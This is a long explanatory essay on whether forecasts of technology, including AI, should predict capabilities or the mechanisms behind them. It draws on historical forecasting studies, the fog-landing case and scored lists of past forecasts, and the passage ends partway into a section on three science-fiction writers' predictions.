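# Should AI forecasts predict capabilities or mechanisms?

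## What is the difference between forecasting a capability and forecasting a mechanism?

A capability forecast is a prediction of what a future system will be able to do, without specifying how. For example, someone might predict that passengers will fly from London to Sydney in four hours by 2050. A mechanism forecast is a prediction of the technical approach, design, method or component that a system will use, such as a prediction that airliners will run on hydrogen by 2050. Forecasters often combine the two kinds in one sentence. Military planners and companies have used both for decades, and both are common in predictions about artificial intelligence (AI).

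The distinction matters when someone checks old predictions. If capability forecasts come true more often, planners should perhaps rely on them, unless the only reason is that they claim less. No large study appears to have sorted old forecasts into capabilities and mechanisms, so most of the evidence has to come from rereading lists that other people scored for other reasons. The definitions need some care because the answer can depend on how a single sentence is classified.

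### One event at four levels

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students work on six hard problems over two days, and the best win gold medals. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI system to reach the gold-medal standard. The forecaster could state that expectation at at least four different levels.

A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do, such as score enough points for gold. An impact forecast predicts what will change in the world as a result, for example that most research mathematicians will use AI to check their proofs within five years of that score. A mechanism forecast predicts how the system will achieve the capability, and it can cover both the technical approach and the details of implementation. One forecaster might bet on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text,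 writing its proofs in ordinary English. Another might bet on a program that searches for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. A more detailed forecast might add that the language model will write several hundred attempts at each problem, and that a second copy of it will grade them and pick one.

A forecast can be right at one level and wrong at another. AI might win gold, but mathematicians might still not use it because of cost or distrust. Or a forecaster might predict that a system using formal language will win the medal by a certain date, and a system that writes in English might win it on time. That forecaster was right about the capability but wrong about the mechanism, and a single score for the whole prediction wouldn't show which part was right.

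Where the line falls between capability and mechanism depends on whose needs one has in mind. A workable test is whether the user would mind if someone replaced the insides with something else that did the same job. Engineers formalize this by describing products by their functions, the jobs they do for a user. *Functional technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi et al., 2016) writes each function as a verb with an object, such as "contain liquid". A drinking cup has to contain liquid, but it can be made of glass, plastic or wood. A capability can also be made more specific without becoming a mechanism. "Contain liquid" fits a barrel as well as a cup. Requiring the amount to be a mouthful or two, light enough to lift to the lips, rules out the barrel but still leaves the material open.

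### The distinction in technological forecasting

The distinction between forecasting a capability and forecasting a mechanism did not begin with AI. Joseph Martino, a US Air Force officer who became one of the main writers on technological forecasting, set it out in *Forecasting the Progress of Technology* (*Air University Review*, 1969). He took his definition of forecasting from Ralph Lenz, an earlier Air Force forecaster, who described it as predicting "the invention, characteristics, dimensions, or performance of a machine serving some useful purpose". Martino argued that a forecaster may predict performance beyond the physical limits of every existing device without specifying how engineers will get past them. Such a forecast, he wrote, "predicts that an invention will have been made but does not do the inventing".

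Martino's standard illustration was lighting. A forecaster can follow one kind of lamp, whose efficiency typically climbs slowly, then fast, then levels off as it nears some natural limit. Or the forecaster can plot each successive kind of lamp as a single point on one graph and draw a line through the points, measuring efficiency in lumens per watt (light given out for power used). Anyone who extends that line can estimate the efficiency to expect in a given year, but not whether it will come from a better version of today's lamp or from something new. In *How Forecasters Forecast*, a radio interview from The Future Of, Martino traced the sequence from the paraffin candle through kerosene and acetylene lamps to Edison's carbon filament. He thought the line was good enough that someone in 1940 could have predicted something like the gallium arsenide diode, though he doubted that anyone had.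 That person could have used the line to predict the diode's efficiency, but not that it would be a semiconductor.

The terms "functional capability" and "technical approach" come from this tradition. An old version of Wikipedia's *Technology forecasting* gives each technical approach its own growth curve, showing how much functional capability it has reached, and draws one overall trend curve across them all. In *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting* (1969), Novick and Pardee of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US military, advised forecasters to choose a measure that covers most of the technical approaches likely to come out of research during the forecast period and that bears directly on something the user needs, such as range, speed, accuracy or payload.

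Choosing which measure of a capability to forecast can be difficult. Martino pointed out that the top speed of new transport aircraft had hardly changed during the 1960s, because flight just above the speed of sound was so uneconomic. Their productivity, payload multiplied by cruising speed, had risen steadily over the same years. He considered productivity closer to what a transport aircraft is for. Someone forecasting the capability of transport aircraft in 1960 could therefore have correctly predicted little change if they measured top speed, or steady growth if they measured productivity.

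Later definitions separated the levels less clearly. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) adapted the 1969 definition to include timing, materials, techniques, processes and the "rate of diffusion" (how fast people adopt a technology). Diffusion is an impact in the sense used above. Under a definition this broad, a list of "technology forecasts" may include predictions at any of the four levels, so a reader has to check the level of each item.

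### When the forecaster did not say which was meant

Two officials of the US Army's research laboratory ran into this problem when they tried to score such a list. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from writings of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. They asked ten senior Army scientists to judge which had come true. The judges had trouble with some of the wording, and one reason was that a forecast about "technology" can refer to three different things:

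- a component, valuable in itself but of no direct use to anyone until engineers build it into something larger;
- a complete system in the hands of its intended user;
- an ultimate capability, the benefit to the user, which some possibly unspecified system will deliver.

One statement on the list was "Multispectral sensors will be available". (Such sensors record several bands of light at once, often including infrared.) A judge could mark it differently on the same facts, depending on what the forecaster meant. If the forecaster meant a component, a working sensor is enough to make the statement true. If the forecaster meant a system, the judge should look for an aircraft or vehicle that carries the sensor and a crew that can use it. If the forecaster meant the benefit, such as soldiers spotting camouflaged targets, a different device that did the job would arguably count too.

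Kott and Perconti and their judges dealt with this by assuming that each statement referred to a system, either one with certain features or one able to perform a certain function. This helped, but the judges still had to decide exactly which system a writer had meant two or three decades earlier, and they could decide differently without noticing. Six judges gave half credit and one gave none to the statement that a "combat air platform" would use tilt-rotor (rotors that swivel, so that the aircraft takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane). Tilt-rotor transports were in military service by then, so the doubt was probably over the word "combat".

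The three categories only partly overlap with the distinction between capabilities and mechanisms. For the soldier, a prediction about a component is usually a mechanism forecast. But the engineer who builds the sensor also has users, and for them "a sensor that can tell paint from leaves at five kilometres" is a capability.

### General and vague

Capability forecasts and mechanism forecasts can each be loose or precise, and Kott and Perconti's list contains all four combinations. They grouped their statements by military purpose, so the sorting here is an interpretation.

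| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The battlefield picture will update automatically about every 20 seconds | Cyber and electronic warfare systems will cause information overload in the enemy's command |
| Mechanism | A hydrogen fuel cell will power a vehicle | A combat vehicle will have an "alternative power source" |

The two mechanism examples describe the same part of a vehicle. A judge can check whether a vehicle has a hydrogen fuel cell, but before checking for an "alternative power source", the judge must decide what the source is an alternative to and whether a diesel-electric hybrid qualifies.

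A forecast is general if it would be true in many possible futures, and vague if there are many in which nobody could say whether it was true. "A combat vehicle will drive 300 kilometres without an internal combustion engine" is more general than the fuel-cell statement, because a battery-powered vehicle would also satisfy it, but it is hardly vague. In the Olympiad example, "an AI system will reach the gold-medal score, by whatever method" is general about the method but exact about the result. "AI will reason like a mathematician" is vague, and so is "AI will succeed at mathematics by combining learning with symbolic methods". The second sounds technical, but almost any successful system could be described as such a combination.

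Martino later offered a checklist that helps locate vagueness. *Technological Forecasting* (Fleisher and Bensoussan, 2007) summarises its four elements: a time horizon, a specific technology, some parameters of that technology, and a probability. The fuel-cell statement is a fairly exact mechanism forecast, but it has only two of these elements, a technology and, from its source, a date. It gives no probability and no parameters, such as how far the vehicle must go or what it must carry.

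Studies of forecast accuracy tend to exclude the vaguest forecasts. Kott and Perconti sensibly left out phrases such as "growing role of information" because nobody could have assessed them. Published scores therefore cover only forecasts that were clear enough to score, which may not be typical of what forecasters write.

### The vocabulary of scoring

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Novick and Pardee saw the need for them in 1969, because a point on a forecaster's graph might mean that analysis had found no violation of physical law, that a small-scale test had worked, or that a factory was producing units in quantity. Years could separate those stages. They advised forecasters to name the stage they meant and keep to it. For most purposes, they favoured the stage at which enough full-scale tests have shown that the approach works.

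Kott and Perconti used a similar standard. They counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020 and in any technologically developed country, a complete system had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally. They did not require use in battle, because whether a war breaks out depends on politics, so their score left out one kind of impact. They also gave partial credit, for instance when a technology performed one of two predicted functions and armies had stopped wanting the other.

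An Olympiad forecast needs similar rules, such as whether an unofficial attempt after the contest counts, who grades the proofs, and how much time the system may take. Forecasters who assume different rules are predicting different events, so they may give different dates even if they agree about AI.

Once the rules are set, a scorer can calculate a hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. A hit rate means little without a baseline, the probability that an informed person without the forecaster's special insight would have given. Kott and Perconti's list includes a forecast that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, which few informed people in the late 1990s would have doubted, and another that soldiers would have exoskeletons serving as armoured personal transport. A plain hit rate gives both forecasts equal weight.

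A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events to which they gave a 70 percent chance happen, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Checking this requires probabilities, which old forecasts seldom include. Novick and Pardee proposed a form on which forecasters would tick the likelihood, from 0 to 1, of meeting their own projection, of exceeding it by a quarter and of falling short by a quarter. The forecasters on Kott and Perconti's list mostly hedged in words, if at all. To make the statements scorable, Kott and Perconti rewrote "it is possible, if research in Z goes well, that X will be available" as "X will be available". Their list therefore provides a hit rate but no measure of calibration, and removing the hedges is a little unfair to the more careful forecasters.

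The National Research Council committee argued that a forecast succeeds if the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it. By that standard, even a mechanism forecast that named the wrong device could succeed if it led a laboratory to start useful work. But applying the standard requires estimating what the laboratory would have done otherwise, which is much harder than computing a hit rate.

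### Mixed cases

Many real forecasts include both a capability and a mechanism. For example, "A foliage-penetrating radar will be able to see under jungle canopy", also from the military list, predicts both the ability to see under the canopy and the use of radar to do it. If aircraft had gained that ability from lasers instead, the army would have had the capability it wanted, but the forecast would still have been false.

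AI forecasts often combine a capability with a mechanism, as in "a single system trained end to end can do X". X is the capability. "Trained end to end" is the mechanism, and it means that engineers train all the parts of a system together on the final task instead of building separate modules and connecting them. "Single" is harder to classify, because it may matter a lot to a customer who wants one program for algebra, geometry and everything else, but not to one who only wants correct answers and doesn't mind if they come from five programs behind one screen. Forecasters can address this by splitting the forecast into two questions and scoring each, with one asking whether any system can do X and the other asking how the first system to do it was built.

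Some conditions resemble mechanisms but are better treated as part of the capability. Time limits, cost limits and a ban on human help all rule out certain designs, but they also describe what the user gets. The same is true of a rule that an Olympiad system must read the problems in ordinary language, as the students do. A demanding enough capability can also narrow the range of possible mechanisms by itself. Apreda and colleagues observe that nearly all cups are round because square ones are awkward to hold and spill at the edges, so a forecaster who specified only comfortable drinking would have partly predicted the shape.

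Another ambiguity particularly affects mechanism forecasts. "A language model will win gold at the Olympiad" can mean that some AI will win gold and that it will be a language model, or that if any AI wins gold, it will be a language model. Few forecasters say which they mean. If no AI ever wins, the forecast is false on the first reading and untested on the second.

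## Why might a capability be easier to predict than the mechanism behind it?

Around 1930, fog could shut an airfield, and people had very different ideas about how to land an aeroplane in it. Some engineers wanted to guide the pilot down with radio beams, while others wanted to clear the fog, for instance by heating the air over the runway. According to Time's *Fog Eye*, the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. planned to combine radio stations, a television transmitter and a precise model of the airport so that the pilot could "see" the hidden field. In *Flying and Landing in Fog*, Rowe (1929) argued that fog endangers an aeroplane because it has to keep moving forward to stay up, whereas fog would only delay a satisfactory helicopter.

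S. Colum Gilfillan, an American sociologist who studied invention, argued that a forecaster does better to predict the result than the device. He reasoned that a need usually has several "equivalent inventions", different devices that would each meet it. His example was landing in fog. Someone who predicts only that pilots will land in fog is right if any of the devices works. Gilfillan made the argument in "The Prediction of Inventions", a chapter of *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions* (1937), a report by the National Resources Committee, a US government planning body. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) describes the report as the country's first exercise in technological forecasting.

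### Adding up the routes

If any one of several methods would deliver a capability, the capability is at least as probable as the most likely method. This is true however the methods are related, because any future in which radio beams guide aircraft to safe landings in fog is also one in which aircraft land in fog.

How much more likely the capability is than any single method depends on how the methods are related. Suppose the chances of success by a given date are 0.30 for radio beams, 0.30 for heating, 0.25 for television and 0.20 for helicopters. These numbers are invented, and they are assumed to be independent, meaning that one method's success or failure gives no information about the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8, or about 0.29. That leaves about 0.71 for the capability, more than twice the chance of any single method. The forecaster can also allow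 for methods nobody has thought of yet. Giving those an independent chance of 0.20 would raise the total to about 0.76, but someone forecasting mechanisms cannot include them because they cannot be named.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is doubtful here. Hammond's television scheme relied on radio direction-finding, so a problem with radio could have made two of the four methods fail. In the extreme case, the weaker methods work only if the strongest one does, and the capability's probability is just that of the strongest method, 0.30.

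More often, the methods share a precondition. Suppose all four need funding from a large government programme, which has a 0.5 chance of happening. If the original probabilities were conditional on that funding, they all halve, so the capability falls to about 0.35 and the best method to 0.15. If the original probabilities already included the chance of no funding, the methods' chances with funding must be 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, which gives a 0.95 probability that at least one works. Halving that gives about 0.48 for the capability, while the best method stays at 0.30. Either way, the capability can't be more probable than the precondition.

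| Assumption | Capability | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent methods | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Shared precondition of 0.5, not yet counted in the methods' figures | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Shared precondition of 0.5, already counted | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Shared precondition of 0.3, already counted | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A higher probability doesn't necessarily make something easier to predict. Someone who gives the capability 0.71 is about as unsure as someone who gives radio beams 0.30. The Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If these probabilities are right, both forecasters should expect a penalty of about 0.21. The capability forecaster has a clear advantage when forecasts are flat statements without probabilities, as most old ones are, or when there are so many independent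 routes that the capability is nearly certain. With ten independent routes at 0.30 each, the capability's probability reaches 0.97 and its expected penalty drops below 0.03, while each route remains as uncertain as before.

### How pilots came to land in fog

Radio beams won out over other methods of landing aircraft in fog. According to *Landings in Fog*, a newspaper report from January 1947, the US Secretary of Commerce announced that 100 airfields would get an instrument landing system that summer and 55 more in 1948. The system used two electronic beams, one of which marked the glide path.

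Heating the air also cleared fog. Clearing thick fog from one runway approach takes about 1,000 megawatts, the output of a small power station, according to the Irish Times' *Seeking an aeronautical window in the fog*. Many British military airfields had the equipment during the Second World War, but it was too expensive for peacetime. French airports later revived the idea with old jet engines and used it for years. Invention & Technology's *Fogbusters* reports dozens of other attempts to remove fog, using everything from sand to laser beams, that never had much success.

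The capability forecast came true, and one of the losing methods had also worked for a while. But the case supports Gilfillan less than the number of methods suggests. The US Bureau of Standards had built a complete radio landing system by about 1929, so a forecaster who picked radio, the leading method, in 1937 would also have been right. The dozens of ways to disperse fog probably did little to raise the odds of success, since they all faced the same difficulty of changing a huge volume of air.

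The timing was also hard to predict. The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* recalls that F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society in October 1930 that air transport in fog was "immediately practicable", though with an element of risk. When the article appeared in 1963, new British airliners carried automatic landing equipment, but the author was still urging operators to bring it into normal service quickly. Having several routes to a capability makes it more likely to arrive eventually, but helps much less in predicting when, because each route may be slow.

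The fog case also shows a limit to the rule that a capability is at least as probable as its mechanism. The rule holds only if the mechanism forecast means that the mechanism will deliver the capability. "Airports will install radio landing beams" is a mechanism forecast that didn't include that claim, and it came true in the late 1940s, well before automatic landing in fog was routine.

### Equivalent inventions and duplicate inventions

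In *Invention and the Patent System*, a later study for the US Congress, Gilfillan (1964) gave a reason to expect several routes to the same capability. Gilfillan observed that many people usually pursue the same goal at about the same time, some by identical methods and some by "unlike but also feasible methods". Patents encourage this variety because, once the first inventor has one, rivals who don't want to pay royalties or leave the business look for another design that does the same job. News that one method works also spurs competitors. If this is right, the existence of one route raises the chance of others, which makes the capability easier to forecast but the device people will end up using harder to identify.

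Better-known evidence comes from a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922. One of Ogburn's favourite examples was calculus. He argued that if Newton had died young, Leibniz would have found it, and if neither had lived, some other mathematician would have. According to Godin, Ogburn concluded that a culture's existing knowledge does more than individual genius to determine which inventions appear.

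The list supports the claim that particular inventors are replaceable, so predicting that someone will invent something is safer than predicting that a named person will. But it does not show that needs can be met in many different ways. Newton and Leibniz arrived at essentially the same mathematics, with different notation. If separate people keep finding the same mechanism, that is some evidence that mechanisms are predictable too, at least for a person who knows the field as well as the inventors did. The list also has no denominator, because it omits inventions made only once and needs that many people worked on but nobody met. Godin notes that later scholars criticised the method and that Ogburn knew its limits.

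Gilfillan tried to supply a denominator from patent records. Two-thirds of attempts at a patent ended before the application, 43 percent of applications failed at the Patent Office, and courts threw out about 48 percent of the patents that people litigated to a conclusion. He multiplied the survival rates and concluded that about 91 percent of inventions are duplicated, at least by someone who started on the same idea. (He seems to have used 48 percent as the share that survived in court instead of the share that failed. The correct figure would be about 90 percent.) This is surely too high, because attempts also fail when the idea is too obvious, and only about 1 percent of patents reach a lawsuit. A more direct measure, on the same page, is the roughly 2.5 percent of applications that the Patent Office found to overlap with another recent one. That misses duplicate inventors who gave up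 early or never applied, so the true rate must be between the two, and probably nobody knows where.

### Describing an invention before anyone has made it

The philosopher Karl Popper made a different argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific means, because anyone who did would already have made them. So nobody can predict the course of history in so far as it depends on new knowledge. Popper thought some social predictions were still possible, such as an economist's prediction of what will follow if certain conditions hold.

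Alasdair MacIntyre turned this into a story about the wheel in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, a hub and spokes, then realises that this description has already invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it later. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists mainly of working out a radically new concept.

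If the argument is sound, it applies more to mechanisms than to capabilities. The Stone Age forecaster could have said "two people will be able to move a stone that now takes ten" without inventing anything. Martino likewise wrote that someone can forecast performance without doing the inventing. But predicting some capabilities also requires concepts that people lack. In 1850 nobody could have predicted that biologists would edit genes, since nobody had the concept of a gene. At most, a forecaster could have said that breeders would get better at producing the plants they wanted.

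People often describe a mechanism long before they can make it work, so the wheel story does not match the history of most inventions. Godin reports Gilfillan's estimate that important inventions took an average of 176 years to go from the first thought to the first working machine or patent, 24 more to reach practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and another 12 to reach important use. During most of that time, a forecaster could have named the mechanism without inventing it. MacIntyre's argument fails here because describing a thing in outline is a small part of making it, and even in the wheel story the companion still has to find out which wood will not split.

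The 176-year figure is uncertain because it is hard to date the first thought of an invention, and some of the early ideas may have been wishes for a capability, such as flight, with no workable mechanism attached. Gilfillan also started from inventions that succeeded, whereas someone living through those 176 years would have known the right mechanism along with many wrong ones. For inventions of this kind, the forecaster's difficulty is mostly in choosing among known mechanisms, so the point about summing over routes applies again. Popper's and MacIntyre's argument is strongest for routes that nobody has thought of yet.

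A capability forecast can look foolish for years before it comes true because the mechanism that will make it possible is still unknown. Ernest Rutherford, who did much to reveal the structure of the atom, mocked people who predicted that humans would harness its energy. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints the science-fiction writer's account of this as a failure of imagination. Rutherford died in 1937, and the first chain reaction started in Chicago five years later. He knew the existing mechanisms better than his opponents did, and none of them would have worked. Nuclear fission, which made the chain reaction possible, was discovered only in the winter of 1938–39. Clarke concluded that breakthroughs are impossible to anticipate, but that a picture of the future cannot be valid if it leaves them out.

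That lesson is a reason not to say "never", but it gives no reason to expect any particular capability, because nobody can count on a breakthrough they can't foresee. The people Rutherford mocked turned out to be right, but they couldn't have known about fission, so it is unclear how much credit they deserve.

### Predicting the win without the moves

A forecaster can sometimes be confident of an outcome while having little idea how it will come about. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. A poor player watching the game can only guess that each of them will make whatever move looks best, and would guess the same move for either player in the same position. The observer's move predictions therefore don't distinguish between the two players, but the observer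 can still predict that Kasparov will win.

Yudkowsky also gives an everyday example, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend. The visitor can't predict a single turn but expects to reach the airport, because the friend will take another street if one is closed. In both cases, somebody is steering towards a known goal and will correct for whatever happens along the way.

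The sum over routes treats each method as a separate gamble, but a competent person trying to reach a goal does better than that, because they can learn from a failure where to try next. Gilfillan made a similar argument. A single inventor hired to solve a problem may fail or may invent something else, but if a government or company hires several hundred and gives them many problems over the years, the gains become "predictable in value if not fully in nature". His claim is that a large laboratory will produce useful things, which leaves open whether it will produce the one capability that a forecaster has in mind. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton thought Gilfillan's account of invention too deterministic and put more weight on lucky finds.

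The main objection to the chess argument is that it assumes the observer already knows Kasparov is strong. That knowledge comes from hundreds of earlier games against opponents whose strength is also known. For a technology, the "player" is a field of researchers and companies that has usually never solved this particular problem before. Evidence of its strength has to come from elsewhere, such as how often the field has solved problems of similar difficulty, how fast partial results are improving, or how much money and talent are going in. Without such evidence, confidence in the outcome rests on an assumption about how capable the field is.

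The player also has to be strong enough to win from the starting position. Kasparov would lose to another grandmaster if he had to start without his queen. An observer can see that disadvantage before the game, but people often don't know how hard a research problem is until someone solves it.

### When the advantage disappears

If only one route to a capability is feasible, a forecast that names the route is almost as likely to be right as one that doesn't. In the mid-1950s, "someone will put a satellite into orbit by 1960" was hardly more probable than the same forecast with "using a rocket" added, because nobody had another realistic way to do it. The forecast that named the rocket was also more useful to anyone deciding what to build. But the number of routes depends on how finely one divides them, and someone who also predicted the rocket's fuel would have had to choose among several.

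A shared bottleneck has much the same effect, even when the list of routes is long. Any automatic landing system had to be reliable enough for an airline to trust it with a full load of passengers. The Spectator explains that designers worked on this by installing the system in triplicate and adding a device that followed the majority. If no system could have been made that reliable, having ten ways to guide the aircraft automatically would not have helped. A forecaster has to know something about how the systems work to spot such a bottleneck, so the probability given to a capability forecast can depend on close study of the mechanisms, even though the forecast doesn't name one.

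A physical limit can rule out a capability regardless of the mechanism. Martino's trend line for lighting could continue past the limits of each existing kind of lamp. But the lumen is defined by the sensitivity of the human eye, so even a lamp that turned all its power into light of the colour the eye sees best would give only 683 lumens per watt. A capability forecast of 1,000 is therefore false whatever anyone invents, though a mechanism forecast that some particular lamp will reach 150 might well be true.

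The need may also go away, or something cheap may meet it well enough. In the 1930s and 1940s, several forecasters expected a machine that would receive a newspaper by radio and print it in the home. In a 1947 passage reprinted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, Ogburn noted that a newspaper from a central press, delivered by mail or messenger, was a low-priced substitute. Farmers, who waited longest for their papers, might have bought the machine, but only those with electricity could use it, and they might have preferred to spend the money on another invention. Gilfillan still listed the radio-printed newspaper in 1964 among the fundamental inventions that deserved more support, next to television and the helicopter. The machine was technically possible, so a forecast that engineers would be able to print a newspaper in the home was correct, but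 a forecast that households would have one failed because too few people wanted it.

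## What do scored lists of past technology forecasts show?

Several researchers have checked old lists of technology forecasts and counted how many came true. They compared results by field, forecasting method, time horizon or author, but none separated forecasts of capabilities from forecasts of mechanisms. Some published verdicts on individual forecasts, so anyone can sort those into the two groups.

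### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener. They named one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002) evaluated these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts with industrial or academic backgrounds independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, and a 4 or 5 a mistake. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

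This rule is strict because a single 3 could make a forecast fail, unless another judge thought it remarkable. Seven 2s and one 3 average 2.125. The scale also combines whether the event happened with whether predicting it was clever, and it has no grade for a dull prediction that came true.

About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. The pass rate was about 80 percent in computers and communication, and at most about 50 percent in each of the other eight fields, including defence, aerospace, materials and health. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the capability and cost of computing that were already apparent in 1967.

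Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected to do much better. They wrote that some responsible person could be found who would call each innovation very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. They separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds from five to one against to five to one on. If they considered every item on the main list more likely than those, they must have given each a probability above 83 percent. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though their book also denies that it is trying to predict anything in particular. Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so there is no baseline for comparison. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the four best-rated items, and it probably seemed a fairly safe forecast at the time.

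### Military forecasts for 2020

The list of 81 military forecasts whose wording gave its judges so much trouble scored highest, averaging 0.76 on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Kott and Perconti collected 637 assessments from their ten experts, at least four for each statement. Where the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

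Looser measures gave higher figures. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 percent) were at least half true, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. The 89 percent figure is a weak measure of accuracy, because a research programme can stay active for decades without reaching its goal. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti restated the result as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

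Forecasts about information technologies scored higher here too. The 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. Of the individual topics, sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons for targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance would produce such a gap between the two groups less than 4 percent of the time, even with the less favourable way of counting half-true statements. They called the reasons for the gap "far from obvious".

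Some of the low score for direct-fire weapons was unavoidable. One forecaster predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry a laser weapon by 2020, while two others predicted an airborne laser that could destroy another aircraft. The list has a similar conflict over electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair could be right, so the four could not average more than 0.5, however well the forecasters understood the technology.

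These clashes also show that a forecast can score a hit by correctly predicting that a mechanism will not arrive. At least five of the 81 statements are negative. A forecaster who thought new mechanisms usually fail could score well by picking many of them and predicting that each would fail, so a hit rate for mechanism forecasts depends on how many of those forecasts are negative.

### Right event, wrong date

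Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2005. Other scorers have also required the right date. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports on work for the US Defense Department that covered about 300 forecasts. A forecast counted as correct only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, and longer ones only 14 percent. Of the nine attributes tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference.

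A co-author of that study then applied the same rule to long-range forecasts alone. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), analysts extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents chosen by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The forecasts covered economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. The analysts found 761 specific enough to assess and could verify the outcomes of 435, of which 152 (35 percent) succeeded. The success rate for technology forecasts alone was 37 percent.

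The table shows the eight documents with the most verified forecasts. Its last column comes from the analysts' ratings of how much they had to interpret a forecast or its evidence to reach a verdict, from 1 ("all interpretation") to 5 ("no interpretation").

| Document | Method | Verified forecasts | Success | Needed moderate or more interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | Quantitative trends | 28 | 68% | 79% |
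| UN, urban and rural population | Quantitative trends | 40 | 43% | 43% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* | Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 44% |
| UN, world economy to 2000 | Models | 38 | 39% | 24% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | Scenarios | 32 | 38% | 40% |
| *The Global 2000 Report* | Models | 49 | 37% | 41% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* | Scenarios | 76 | 25% | 38% |
| Gordon and Helmer (RAND) | Mostly expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 46% |

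Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded significantly more often than those from scenarios or expert opinion. But the comparison is weak, because the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effect of the document. All the expert forecasts come from one 1964 RAND report, which has many forecasts about lunar bases and flights to Mars. Success rates also differed widely between documents that used the same method. With quantitative trends, *Outlook for Space* had a success rate of 68 percent, while a United Nations agriculture report had 20 percent on ten forecasts. *Outlook for Space* also needed the most interpretation, so generous scoring may have raised its rate, although the other documents show no clear link between interpretation and success.

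The 30 percent rule greatly lowers the success rate. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins kept for statistical analysis, at least 236 (56 percent) described something that eventually happened, but only 36 percent described something that happened within the time the rule allows. Of the 58 expert forecasts, 10 succeeded, although 19 of the predicted events occurred, on average about six years earlier than the experts had said. The rule also allows larger errors in longer forecasts, since a 30-year forecast may miss by nine years and a 10-year forecast by only three. This may be why Mullins, unlike Fye et al., found no difference in success between horizons.

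In Mullins's trimmed sample, about a third of the expert forecasts eventually came true, compared with two-thirds of the forecasts from quantitative trends. These data do not repeat the pattern in the earlier study by Fye et al., which also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The difference matters here because many capability forecasts are claims about whether something will happen.

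Mullins is the only one of these researchers to calculate a baseline, which is how often someone would be right by guessing a random year within the next 36 for an event that will occur at a random time within the next 59. Under the 30 percent rule, this guesser would be right 21 percent of the time. Mullins concludes that every method beat this, but expert opinion scored 17 percent, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance. However, 21 percent is too high a baseline for forecasts of events like a lunar base, because the guesser already knows that the event will happen, which no real forecaster could have known.

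### Three science-fiction writers

One project classified predictions by something close to the distinction between capabilities and impacts. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports how the consultancy Arb Research scored the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he asked for these three because people remember them for their stories, so their fame does not depend on having predicted well. Arb's researchers went through 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also noted whether each one was purely about what technology could do or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

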